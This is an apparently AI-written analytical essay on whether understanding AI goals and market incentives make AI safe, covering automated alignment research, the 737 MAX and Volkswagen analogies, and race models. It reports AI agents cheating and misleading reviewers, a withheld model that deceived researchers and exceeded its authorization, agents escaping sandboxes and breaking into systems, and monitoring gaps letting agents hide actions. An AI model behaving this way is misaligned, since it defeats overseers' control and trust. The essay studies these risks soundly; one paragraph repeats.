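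The argument from convergence to catastrophe depends on designers being unsure, before they release an agent, whether it will seek power. The instrument would weaken that argument by letting them check.

Knowing a system's goal doesn't remove its subgoals, though. The coffee robot still has a reason to stay on, and a system that calculates digits of pi still has a reason to acquire more computers. But designers who know the goal can predict which resources the system would seek and whether it would resist being switched off. They can also judge how far it would go, which Thorstad says we can't infer from the claim that agents will pursue power alone. The instrument would show how much the agent values continuing under human control, how much it values gaining control itself, and how much weight it gives to people losing control.

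The agent's subgoals could change soon after the designers read them. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns, even while it protects its final goal. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, began looking for money only partway through its attempt to publish a malicious package, so anyone who read its plans at the start would probably have found nothing about money. Designers would therefore need to keep reading an agent's plans as it worked, or be good at predicting what its goal would lead it to do next.

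### A wrong goal that is hard to correct

Amodei compared good interpretability to an MRI scan, and a scan can show a tumour that no surgeon can remove. Designers who found a wrong goal before release could keep the system switched off, which is safe but leaves them without a product. Switching it off could be harder after release, when customers may depend on it and thousands of copies may be running. A system with a wrong goal would also have a reason to resist correction. Interpretability tools would let the designers see this resistance, but they would still need a way to change the goal without breaking something else.

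Research suggests that developers can reduce many faults fairly quickly once they can measure them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in other models. The faults included deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small models, with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

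Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate monitor read the code beforehand and rejected any method that used test questions or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

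share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model whose test score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score (1). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives a mean of only 30% (√(0.9 × 0.1)), so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the model's behaviour on a single test.

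According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best methods beat all of the researchers' methods. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine them.

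In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the model's score on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic calls the winning method roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but according to the paper, the result covers only the ten faults and doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

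The study supports the correction step of the designers' reply. It also suggests that designers don't always need to understand a fault to fix it. Some methods adjusted the models' internal activity, but the agents chose among methods mainly by trial and error.

However, someone had already identified every one of these faults and learned to measure it. The study's original title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made a broader claim than its revised title does. Chen and colleagues say agents would have no measure to improve if a fault were so new or rare that nobody had built a test for it. They also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. This matters because a modest amount of narrow training undid good behaviour in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

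Fixing one fault can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which can reduce sycophancy, may reinforce bad tendencies that a model already has. They therefore had Sonnet 5 work on all ten faults together and discard any method that made any of them significantly worse. The small models had no way to interfere with their own retraining, so the study doesn't show how hard it would be to correct a system that could interfere.

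The agents doing the research weren't entirely trustworthy either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says this might not be true of future models.

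Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could fail even if no agent cheated. Parts of alignment research have no clear measure of success, and people find it hard to judge whether an AI system has done them well. Both the agents and the people supervising them could therefore miss errors, and the supervisors would end up confident in a system that was still misaligned. Perfect understanding would solve this particular problem, because designers could read the retrained system's goal and see whether the correction had worked.

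### An intended goal in an unforeseen setting

Designers might give a system exactly the goal they had in mind and later find that it was a bad one. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes Russell's explanation of how this can happen. A system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

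For example, a delivery company might tell a system to schedule its drivers so that they deliver as many parcels as possible. If each driver delivers 20 parcels an hour and the objective doesn't mention rest, the best schedule has everyone driving 24 hours a day. Designers who read the system's goal would find nothing wrong, because they chose it, but they would notice the problem when they read the schedule.

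Most real cases would be harder to spot, since the harmful plan may not exist until the system encounters a situation that nobody imagined. The designers would then have to predict both the situation and the system's response. Knowing everything about the system would help them predict its response, but it wouldn't help much in predicting the situation, which depends on the rest of the world.

A company could examine one agent thoroughly and still be surprised by what a thousand of them do together, as OpenAI was when its agents began exchanging messages. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), Anthropic researchers found that teams of agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

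Designers can partly protect themselves by making a system's final goal to do what people mean. The system then has a reason to ask before doing something they might not want. An instrument that shows what goal a system has would be very useful here, because designers could check whether training had produced the one they intended. But the system would still have to recognise when a situation was unusual enough to ask about.

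### An owner who wants to do harm

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, wrote that the danger of the machine comes from "what man makes of it". Pinker quotes this with approval and finds it reassuring, because he trusts the laws and norms of open societies to restrain what people do with machines. He argues that political repression has depended far more on institutions than on technology. Britain jailed the philosopher Bertrand Russell for his pacifist opinions during the First World War, when the wireless was the most advanced means of communication. Rich democracies have not put a monitored camera in every bedroom, though they have long had the technology to do it.

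This is a reasonable argument that good institutions can make a dangerous technology safe to live with, but the safety then comes from the institutions rather than from understanding the technology. Where institutions are bad, a better understanding of AI could make things worse, because it would help an owner build a system that reliably obeyed harmful orders. A system that helped its designers seize power would still count as aligned, if alignment means having the goals that the designers intend.

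Pinker also says that democratic governments lack the will and the means to watch an unruly population so closely. Capable AI could provide the means, by reading and listening to far more than any police force could. People would then have to rely more on their government not wanting to watch them.

### Releasing a system despite a known danger

Pinker thinks that stories about AI destroying the world by accident are self-refuting, because they require people to be "so gifted" that they can design an all-powerful machine, "yet so idiotic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it. He says the way to avoid a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off is not to build one.

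This objection is a good one against a story in which one group of people builds a machine and hands over everything at once, and it is stronger if the builders can read the machine's plans. But the people with the talent to build a system may not decide when to release it. Engineers may understand the danger while their managers ignore them or never hear about it.

People could also give an AI control gradually. A company might let an agent read its email, then edit its code, then make payments, after it passes tests at each step. Each new permission may look sensible given the ones before it. Pinker says that without human cooperation a hostile AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", but companies have good reason to cooperate with an agent that saves them money.

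Testing before release isn't always safe either. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened during tests. "Don't build one" is good advice, but Pinker's argument works only if everyone able to build one follows it. Some may go ahead because they fear a rival will.

LeCun made a similar argument in a 2016 Facebook post, which Muehlhauser reproduces. LeCun wrote that machines taking over the world would require "many stupid engineering mistakes and ridiculously bad design", combined with no regard for safety. He compared this to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. LeCun marked the post as not really serious, but Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the joke was a proposal later in the post and took this part seriously. He replied that LeCun was arguing against malevolent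 machines, whereas the worry is that machines will pursue useful subgoals that happen to harm people.

LeCun is right that a disaster is less likely if it requires many mistakes, but how much less depends on whether the mistakes have a common cause. If a disaster requires five independent mistakes, each with a 10% chance, it will happen in one project in 100,000. Now suppose that one project in ten is badly rushed, and that each mistake has a 60% chance of happening in a rushed project and about a 4.4% chance in any other. Each mistake still has a 10% chance on average, but if the mistakes are otherwise independent, all five will happen together in about one project in 130.

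The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of many mistakes combining at a company full of skilled engineers. US regulators certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which its Democratic staff wrote in 2020, blames a series of failures: Boeing's engineers made faulty technical assumptions, including about how quickly pilots would respond; its managers were not open about problems; and the regulator's oversight was "grossly insufficient". The report also blames production pressures, a kind of common cause that makes several mistakes likely at once.

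According to AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, the committee concluded that Boeing employees had raised safety concerns about MCAS, a flight control system on the aircraft, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or failed to address them adequately. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reports that the investigators also found that the company had been deceptive. The failure therefore came partly from a lack of understanding and partly from not acting on what people already knew.

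An inspector would reject LeCun's car without brakes, but the regulator certified the 737 MAX, and both it and Boeing suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The aircraft's two fatal crashes show that a dangerous design doesn't have to look ridiculous, and that a first disaster doesn't always prevent a second. On the other hand, the House Transportation Committee calls two such crashes of a newly certified aircraft extraordinary, given how much safer flying had become over the previous two decades. LeCun could fairly say that aviation shows how rarely so many mistakes coincide when engineers and regulators take safety seriously.

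The carmaker Volkswagen is a clearer example of a company that knew what it was doing. It cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. A company can't do that for seven years by accident, and a better understanding of its engines wouldn't have made it stop. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses both companies to argue that cutting corners can be good for business. It says both were giants in highly competitive industries and still are, despite huge settlements and damage to their reputations.

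The page was written by people who want to stop the development of superintelligent AI, and the two famous scandals they picked can't show how often companies behave like this. The harm was also very different from an AI catastrophe. Volkswagen's managers had little reason to fear that exhaust fumes would kill them, whereas the head of an AI company would die too if its system killed everyone. But the two cases are counterexamples to the claim that only idiots would release something they had reason to think was dangerous. Volkswagen and Boeing employed plenty of clever people, and some of them knew enough to object.

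## Whether self-interest leads firms to build safe systems

Despite scandals like those at Volkswagen and Boeing, most products work and don't hurt the people who buy them, even though the companies that sell them want to make money. Economists usually explain this by arguing that dangerous products are bad for profits, and the designers' reply assumes that the same will be true of AI.

### The market argument

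In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out the standard argument that self-interest leads firms to make safe products, although they argue that it is weaker for AI than for most products. If customers know how safe a product is, they will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. Accidents also damage a company's reputation and can lead to lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has reason to invest in safety, even if it cares only about profit.

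Anthropic has said something similar about itself. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that its brand and financial results could suffer if it failed to manage AI safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* cites an estimate that the sale could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so its owners could lose a lot if an accident frightened customers away.

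Customers are also often paying partly for safety, as in Pinker's example of the dam. When a company trains its agent to understand what users mean and to stay within its instructions, the same training makes the product both safer and more useful.

The people who run AI companies would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, and Carlsmith counted danger to the decision-makers among their reasons for caution. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually favours free markets, argues that a worker who quits an AI company changes little because the company will hire a replacement. A commenter asks whether this excuse works for a chief executive, who has far more control over the company's spending. If he values his own survival and thinks superintelligence is close and deadly, it is hard to see why he would keep paying people to build it.

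Companies also employ people who care about the effects of their work. Askell and colleagues treat companies as pure profit-seekers in order to study a worst case, but they don't find the assumption plausible and warn that it can be self-fulfilling. They expect other motives mostly to make companies more careful.

### Three harms that markets handle differently

The argument that profit leads firms to build safe systems holds only if buyers can judge how safe a product is, the harm falls on the buyer or the seller, people can trace the harm to the product, and the company survives to pay for it. How many of these conditions hold depends on what goes wrong.

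| Condition | A coding agent deletes a customer's files | A model helps a stranger attack a third party | People lose control of a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can judge the risk | Fairly well, from experience | They have little reason to try | Hardly at all |
| The harm falls on buyer or seller | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, and on everyone else |
| People can trace the harm | Usually | Sometimes | Perhaps too late |
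| The company survives to pay | Almost certainly | Usually | Probably not |

Markets should deal reasonably well with common failures, such as deleted files. Suppose an agent destroys something important once in every 10,000 tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a day will see this happen about every ten days, and can complain, warn others or switch to another agent. If it happened once in a billion tasks, the same customer would see it about once every 2,700 years. Buyers therefore learn about common failures from experience, but very little about rare ones. They can't easily make up for this by examining the product. Askell and colleagues compare it to the software that flies an aircraft, which buyers couldn't easily check either.

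When a model helps someone carry out an attack, the attacker may be a customer who would pay more for a model with fewer safeguards. Honest customers may also dislike safeguards that sometimes refuse their ordinary requests. The victim may not be a customer at all, and so has no business to take elsewhere. The harm to the victim is an *externality*, a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. Askell and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which wanted regulation to make companies reduce the risks of facial recognition. Without regulation, safeguards might cost a company more than they were worth to it.

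Bad publicity may still give a company a reason to prevent harm, but only if someone can connect the harm with its model. Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had attacked it, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Tracing such harm can therefore depend on the company searching its own records and admitting what it finds, and a company that cared only about its reputation might prefer not to.

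A loss of control would hurt the company too, so the harm isn't purely an externality. But a company can't lose more money than it has. Askell and colleagues note that companies may therefore give too little weight to the most extreme risks. If we value each human life at only $1 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $8,000 trillion, 4,000 times the value of a $2 trillion company. The owners' shares give them almost no reason to distinguish between an accident that bankrupts the company and one that kills everyone.

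Executives have a better reason to build safe systems, which is that an unsafe one could kill them too. If everyone faced the same risk from a new system and gained equally from it, even a selfish chief executive would weigh the risk against the gain much as other people would. In practice, he might gain a fortune and a place in history, while a farmer on another continent faces the same risk of death for slightly cheaper goods. A defender of the self-interest argument can reply that the farmer would gain much more if AI cured most diseases. This would narrow the gap, but the farmer would still have no say in the decision, and people would still disagree about how much risk a cure was worth.

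Fear of death also restrains only people who believe the danger is real. Askell and colleagues point out that a company may be overconfident because it can't measure how risky its own system is. A chief executive who puts the risk at one in a million will behave very differently from one who puts it at one in ten, even if both badly want to live. The motive step of the designers' reply therefore depends partly on the understanding step, because designers must at least know the limits of their understanding.

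### When competition makes companies safer

People often assume that competition makes companies careless. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows that it can do the opposite. In this model, one company provides a language model and several others build competing products on it. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. A chatbot might give someone unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation would suffer. The companies make their decisions in this order:

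1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety training to do itself.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and their choices together determine prices.

The provider pays nothing for accidents in the main version of the model. Each agency's cost per unit sold, before the provider's fee, is:

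cost = a + b ÷ N^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the extra cost that safety training can reduce, N is the effective amount of safety data, and β is how quickly more data reduces accidents. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost. The provider's data helps every agency, but counts for less than an agency's own data because it is less relevant to that agency's business.

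An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For example, suppose there are five agencies, β is 1, and their products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means perfect substitutes). If the provider's investment is held fixed, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

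They may still invest too little, because industry profit leaves out what customers gain from the product. In the same example, the agencies aim for about 3% less safety data than would maximise profits and consumers' gains together. Even that total leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers beyond what the agencies pay for. More competitors don't always help, because each extra agency reduces how much the others sell, so the others gain less from making their chatbots safer.

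The provider has a reason to invest in safety because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. But it invests before it bargains over the fee, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose the provider keeps half of the benefit, the agencies pay a flat subscription, and the effective value of the provider's data grows with the square root of its amount. The provider then invests only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies also do some safety training. The agencies would gain collectively by paying for more investment, but bargaining doesn't lead them to do so.

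OpenAI and Anthropic are providers in this sense, but they also sell chatbots and agents under their own names, so accidents harm them more directly than they harm Tsoy's provider. Tsoy briefly considers a provider that is liable for accidents and finds similar results.

The model covers everyday faults such as toxic language and bad advice, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model also applies fairly well to deleted files. It counts an attack on a third party only to the extent that the attack harms an agency through penalties or a damaged reputation. The main version has only one provider, so it can't show what happens when providers compete.

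Askell and colleagues are more pessimistic about competition because they focus on its effect on speed. In Tsoy's model, safety training lowers an agency's costs, so rivals compete by doing more of it. But if careful testing delays a release, and the first company to release gets the largest reward, rivals may test less. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first isn't always an advantage, since later companies can copy the leader's research and learn what customers want.

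They also ask why drug companies, which have good reasons to hurry, don't all cut corners on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together make those companies bear more of the cost of failures. If so, competition makes companies respond more strongly to the incentives they already have, which can help or harm safety. AI companies don't yet bear most of the cost of harming outsiders.

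Rapid progress could weaken the market argument further. Askell and colleagues imagine a company that suddenly gets more than a decade ahead of everyone else in tools for cyberattack and defence. It could use them to undermine its competitors or seize resources, so the system would be valuable to it whatever customers thought, and unhappy customers could not restrain it once it stopped needing them.

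### What the companies did in 2026

In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying training resumed on 1 October. The company made this public more than three weeks later, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. During the pause, it cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments.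 The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI says it has fixed those flaws.

The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses during a separate review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this when they published their findings in October.

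OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's explanation was milder. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after withholding GPT-6.1.

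The market argument explains OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 well. Few businesses would want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misleads them about its work, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it fixed the problem. This is good evidence that companies will hold back a system with faults buyers would notice.

Self-interest explains the training pauses less directly, because the models involved weren't products. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into its own systems, and another public attack could have brought lawsuits or strict regulation. Both self-interest and concern for others would have been good reasons to pause, so we can't tell from OpenAI's actions which mattered more.

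A safety measure that cost a company a great deal would be a better test. The September pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 on sale within two months. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a report on a small Russian-language site, says that OpenAI rates the replacement as a "critical" cybersecurity risk and that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI development. According to the report, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. If this is right, the company used the delay to improve its controls but kept releasing models with more dangerous abilities.

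Longer pauses would be much more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). CNA reports that Anthropic must make many of its computing payments whether or not it uses the capacity. If a pause left all of the SpaceX capacity idle, 11 days would waste about $1.1 billion and six months nearly $19 billion. Anthropic could use some of it to serve existing customers, so the cost would probably be lower. Still, contracts like this give a company a growing financial reason not to stop for long.

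Sales figures give little sign that customers punished Anthropic for its models' break-ins, which it disclosed on 30 July. Its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog commentary on the filing. Growth had been much faster the quarter before. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, including $11.6 billion from April to June, which implies a rise of nearly 150% from the first quarter to the second.

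The break-ins might have contributed to the slowdown, but thezvi mainly blames unpopular models and a strong rival product from OpenAI. If that is correct, customers were choosing mostly on usefulness. This is roughly what one would expect from the four conditions, since the break-ins harmed outside organisations and gave most customers no reason to fear for their own files.

Anthropic has also made decisions that a company interested only in sales might have avoided. It refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models, and the Defense Department labelled it a national security risk and barred it as a supplier. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against humanity's long-term benefit, and that some investors may value its shares less as a result. Its founders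 will keep control after the IPO, so their views on safety matter more than those of most shareholders. The dispute with the Pentagon is evidence of a motive besides profit, though the restrictions may also have appealed to other customers, and Anthropic's sales kept growing.

In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This disclosure is weaker evidence of its motives than it seems, because companies routinely list everything that might go wrong before they sell shares. David Hsu, a Wharton professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says the company is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

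thezvi reads the filing as playing down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. It also expects to lose to those rivals unless it can use its own AI to build better AI.

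## What racing does to firms' incentives for safety

An AI company that slows down to work on safety gives its rivals time to get ahead. The winner gets most of the benefit, but a disaster caused by any one company harms all of them and everyone else.

Suppose two companies are racing to build a very powerful system. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. If there is a disaster, both get −100. The chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins, so the winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and the loser −60. Both would prefer that nobody built the system, but a company that expects its rival to build it anyway does better by winning. The risk of disaster lowers both figures by 60, so it doesn't affect the choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this cancellation central to its account of the race to artificial general intelligence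 (AGI).

The cancellation fails if a company's own choices change the chance of disaster. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals then has another reason to win, and a company whose haste adds to the risk has a reason to slow down. Models of the race differ mostly in how much a company's caution reduces the risk and whether its rivals can respond to that caution.

### The first race model

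*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters a lot more than cutting corners.

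Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its project is now less likely to succeed, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, which gives s = µ ÷ (e × n)

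"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Skipping precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also makes disaster more likely if it does. When no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, µ is how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions, and e is how much each team minds a rival winning. If µ/(ne) is above 1, the teams take every precaution. If µ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

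Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about one another. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, knowing more about teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, because teams learn when cutting safety could help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely. A team that knows a rival is close behind must cut its own safety to stay ahead, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its project has only a 20% chance of succeeding. But if skill matters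 little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

The teams choose their safety level once, and the first success or disaster ends the game. Real companies release a new model every few months, watch one another and can change course after an accident, so the percentages are useful only for seeing the direction of each factor's effect.

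### Why a race might stop before the bottom

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that companies racing each other are unlikely to cut safety to very low levels. A company that cuts safety to be first might cause a disaster, and all the companies would have better options than a race that made disaster likely. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or make an enforceable agreement about one part of their work, such as publishing their safety research.

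The formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives one reason to agree with him. A team's gain from cutting safety is proportional to s, its level of safety, because winning is worth less to a team whose project will probably end in disaster. Teams therefore have less incentive to cut safety further as they become less safe. Safety falls close to zero only if skill hardly matters or there are a great many teams.

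Whether a company cuts safety also depends on how much it values a rival's success. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, points out that someone might rather see a competitor succeed than have either side build an unfriendly AI. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win, and either one's AI would have a 90% chance of being safe. One company could raise its chance of winning to 60% by lowering its AI's chance of being safe to 80%. If it places no value on its rival's success, cutting safety raises its expected value from 0.45 to 0.48. But if it values its rival's success 80% as much as its own, cutting safety lowers its expected value from 0.81 to 0.77.

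Ord's conclusion is therefore more plausible for companies that expect to live comfortably if a competitor wins than for governments that expect to lose everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first to reach AGI would gain lasting military and economic dominance over the second. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

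Even if Ord is right, the outcome might not be safe enough. A race that stopped at 95% safety would be far from the bottom but would still have a 5% chance of ending in disaster.

### More firms and less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance of "doom" but delays the firm's arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it comes. A firm with several rivals may lose the whole prize if it takes an extra year, whereas a monopolist would lose only a year of profits.

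Tsoy's finding that competition can increase spending on safety comes from a different kind of model, in which accidents raise a company's own costs and there is no prize for finishing first.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that does it, but the firms race anyway. In the example with a prize of 100 and a disaster worth −100, this happens if new competitors push the chance of disaster above 50%. In an article from the university where two of the three economists work (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether they take part or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

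This is a serious problem for the motive step of the designers' reply. If the model is right, a company might keep building AI without believing the danger is small. Its executives might sincerely want a rule that slowed everyone down and still refuse to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this as one explanation for why some companies call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in development.

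The model also complicates proposals to limit firms' access to computing power. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm has enough to work on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power might then raise the chance of doom. The economists also consider mergers, a cautious public project and ways for firms to commit themselves to moving slowly. They expect that if one firm makes a credible commitment, its rivals will slow down too.

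### When firms can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed g. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the leading firm is above it, there is a *hazard*, meaning a chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means keeping level with the threshold.

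In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. The value of each path then depends on five numbers:

- r is the rate at which firms discount future profits
- α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits
- β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and is smaller than α
- g is the speed at which the safety threshold rises, between 0 and 1
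- h is the hazard above the threshold.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β until disaster strikes. If both pace, profits grow at the slower rate g(α − β), without risk. As a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, the two paths are worth:

joint pacing = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

joint racing = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + h)

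If r is 0.3 a year, α − β is 0.2 and g is 0.5, pacing is worth 1 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 5. Racing is worth 6.67 if the hazard h is 0.05 a year, 5 if it is 0.1 and 4 if it is 0.15. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a firm interested only in profit might choose to race even when h is 0.05, which means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years.

Comparing the two values doesn't settle what the firms will do, because neither firm controls the other's speed. Fudenberg and Koh look for *equilibria*, pairs of plans in which neither firm can gain by changing its own plan alone. Their main theorem covers plans that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold. With a constant hazard, it gives these results:

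| Hazard | Equilibria | With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, and no equilibrium in which level firms pace forever from the threshold | h below 0.1 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | h from 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while racing is no longer an equilibrium | h above 0.25 |

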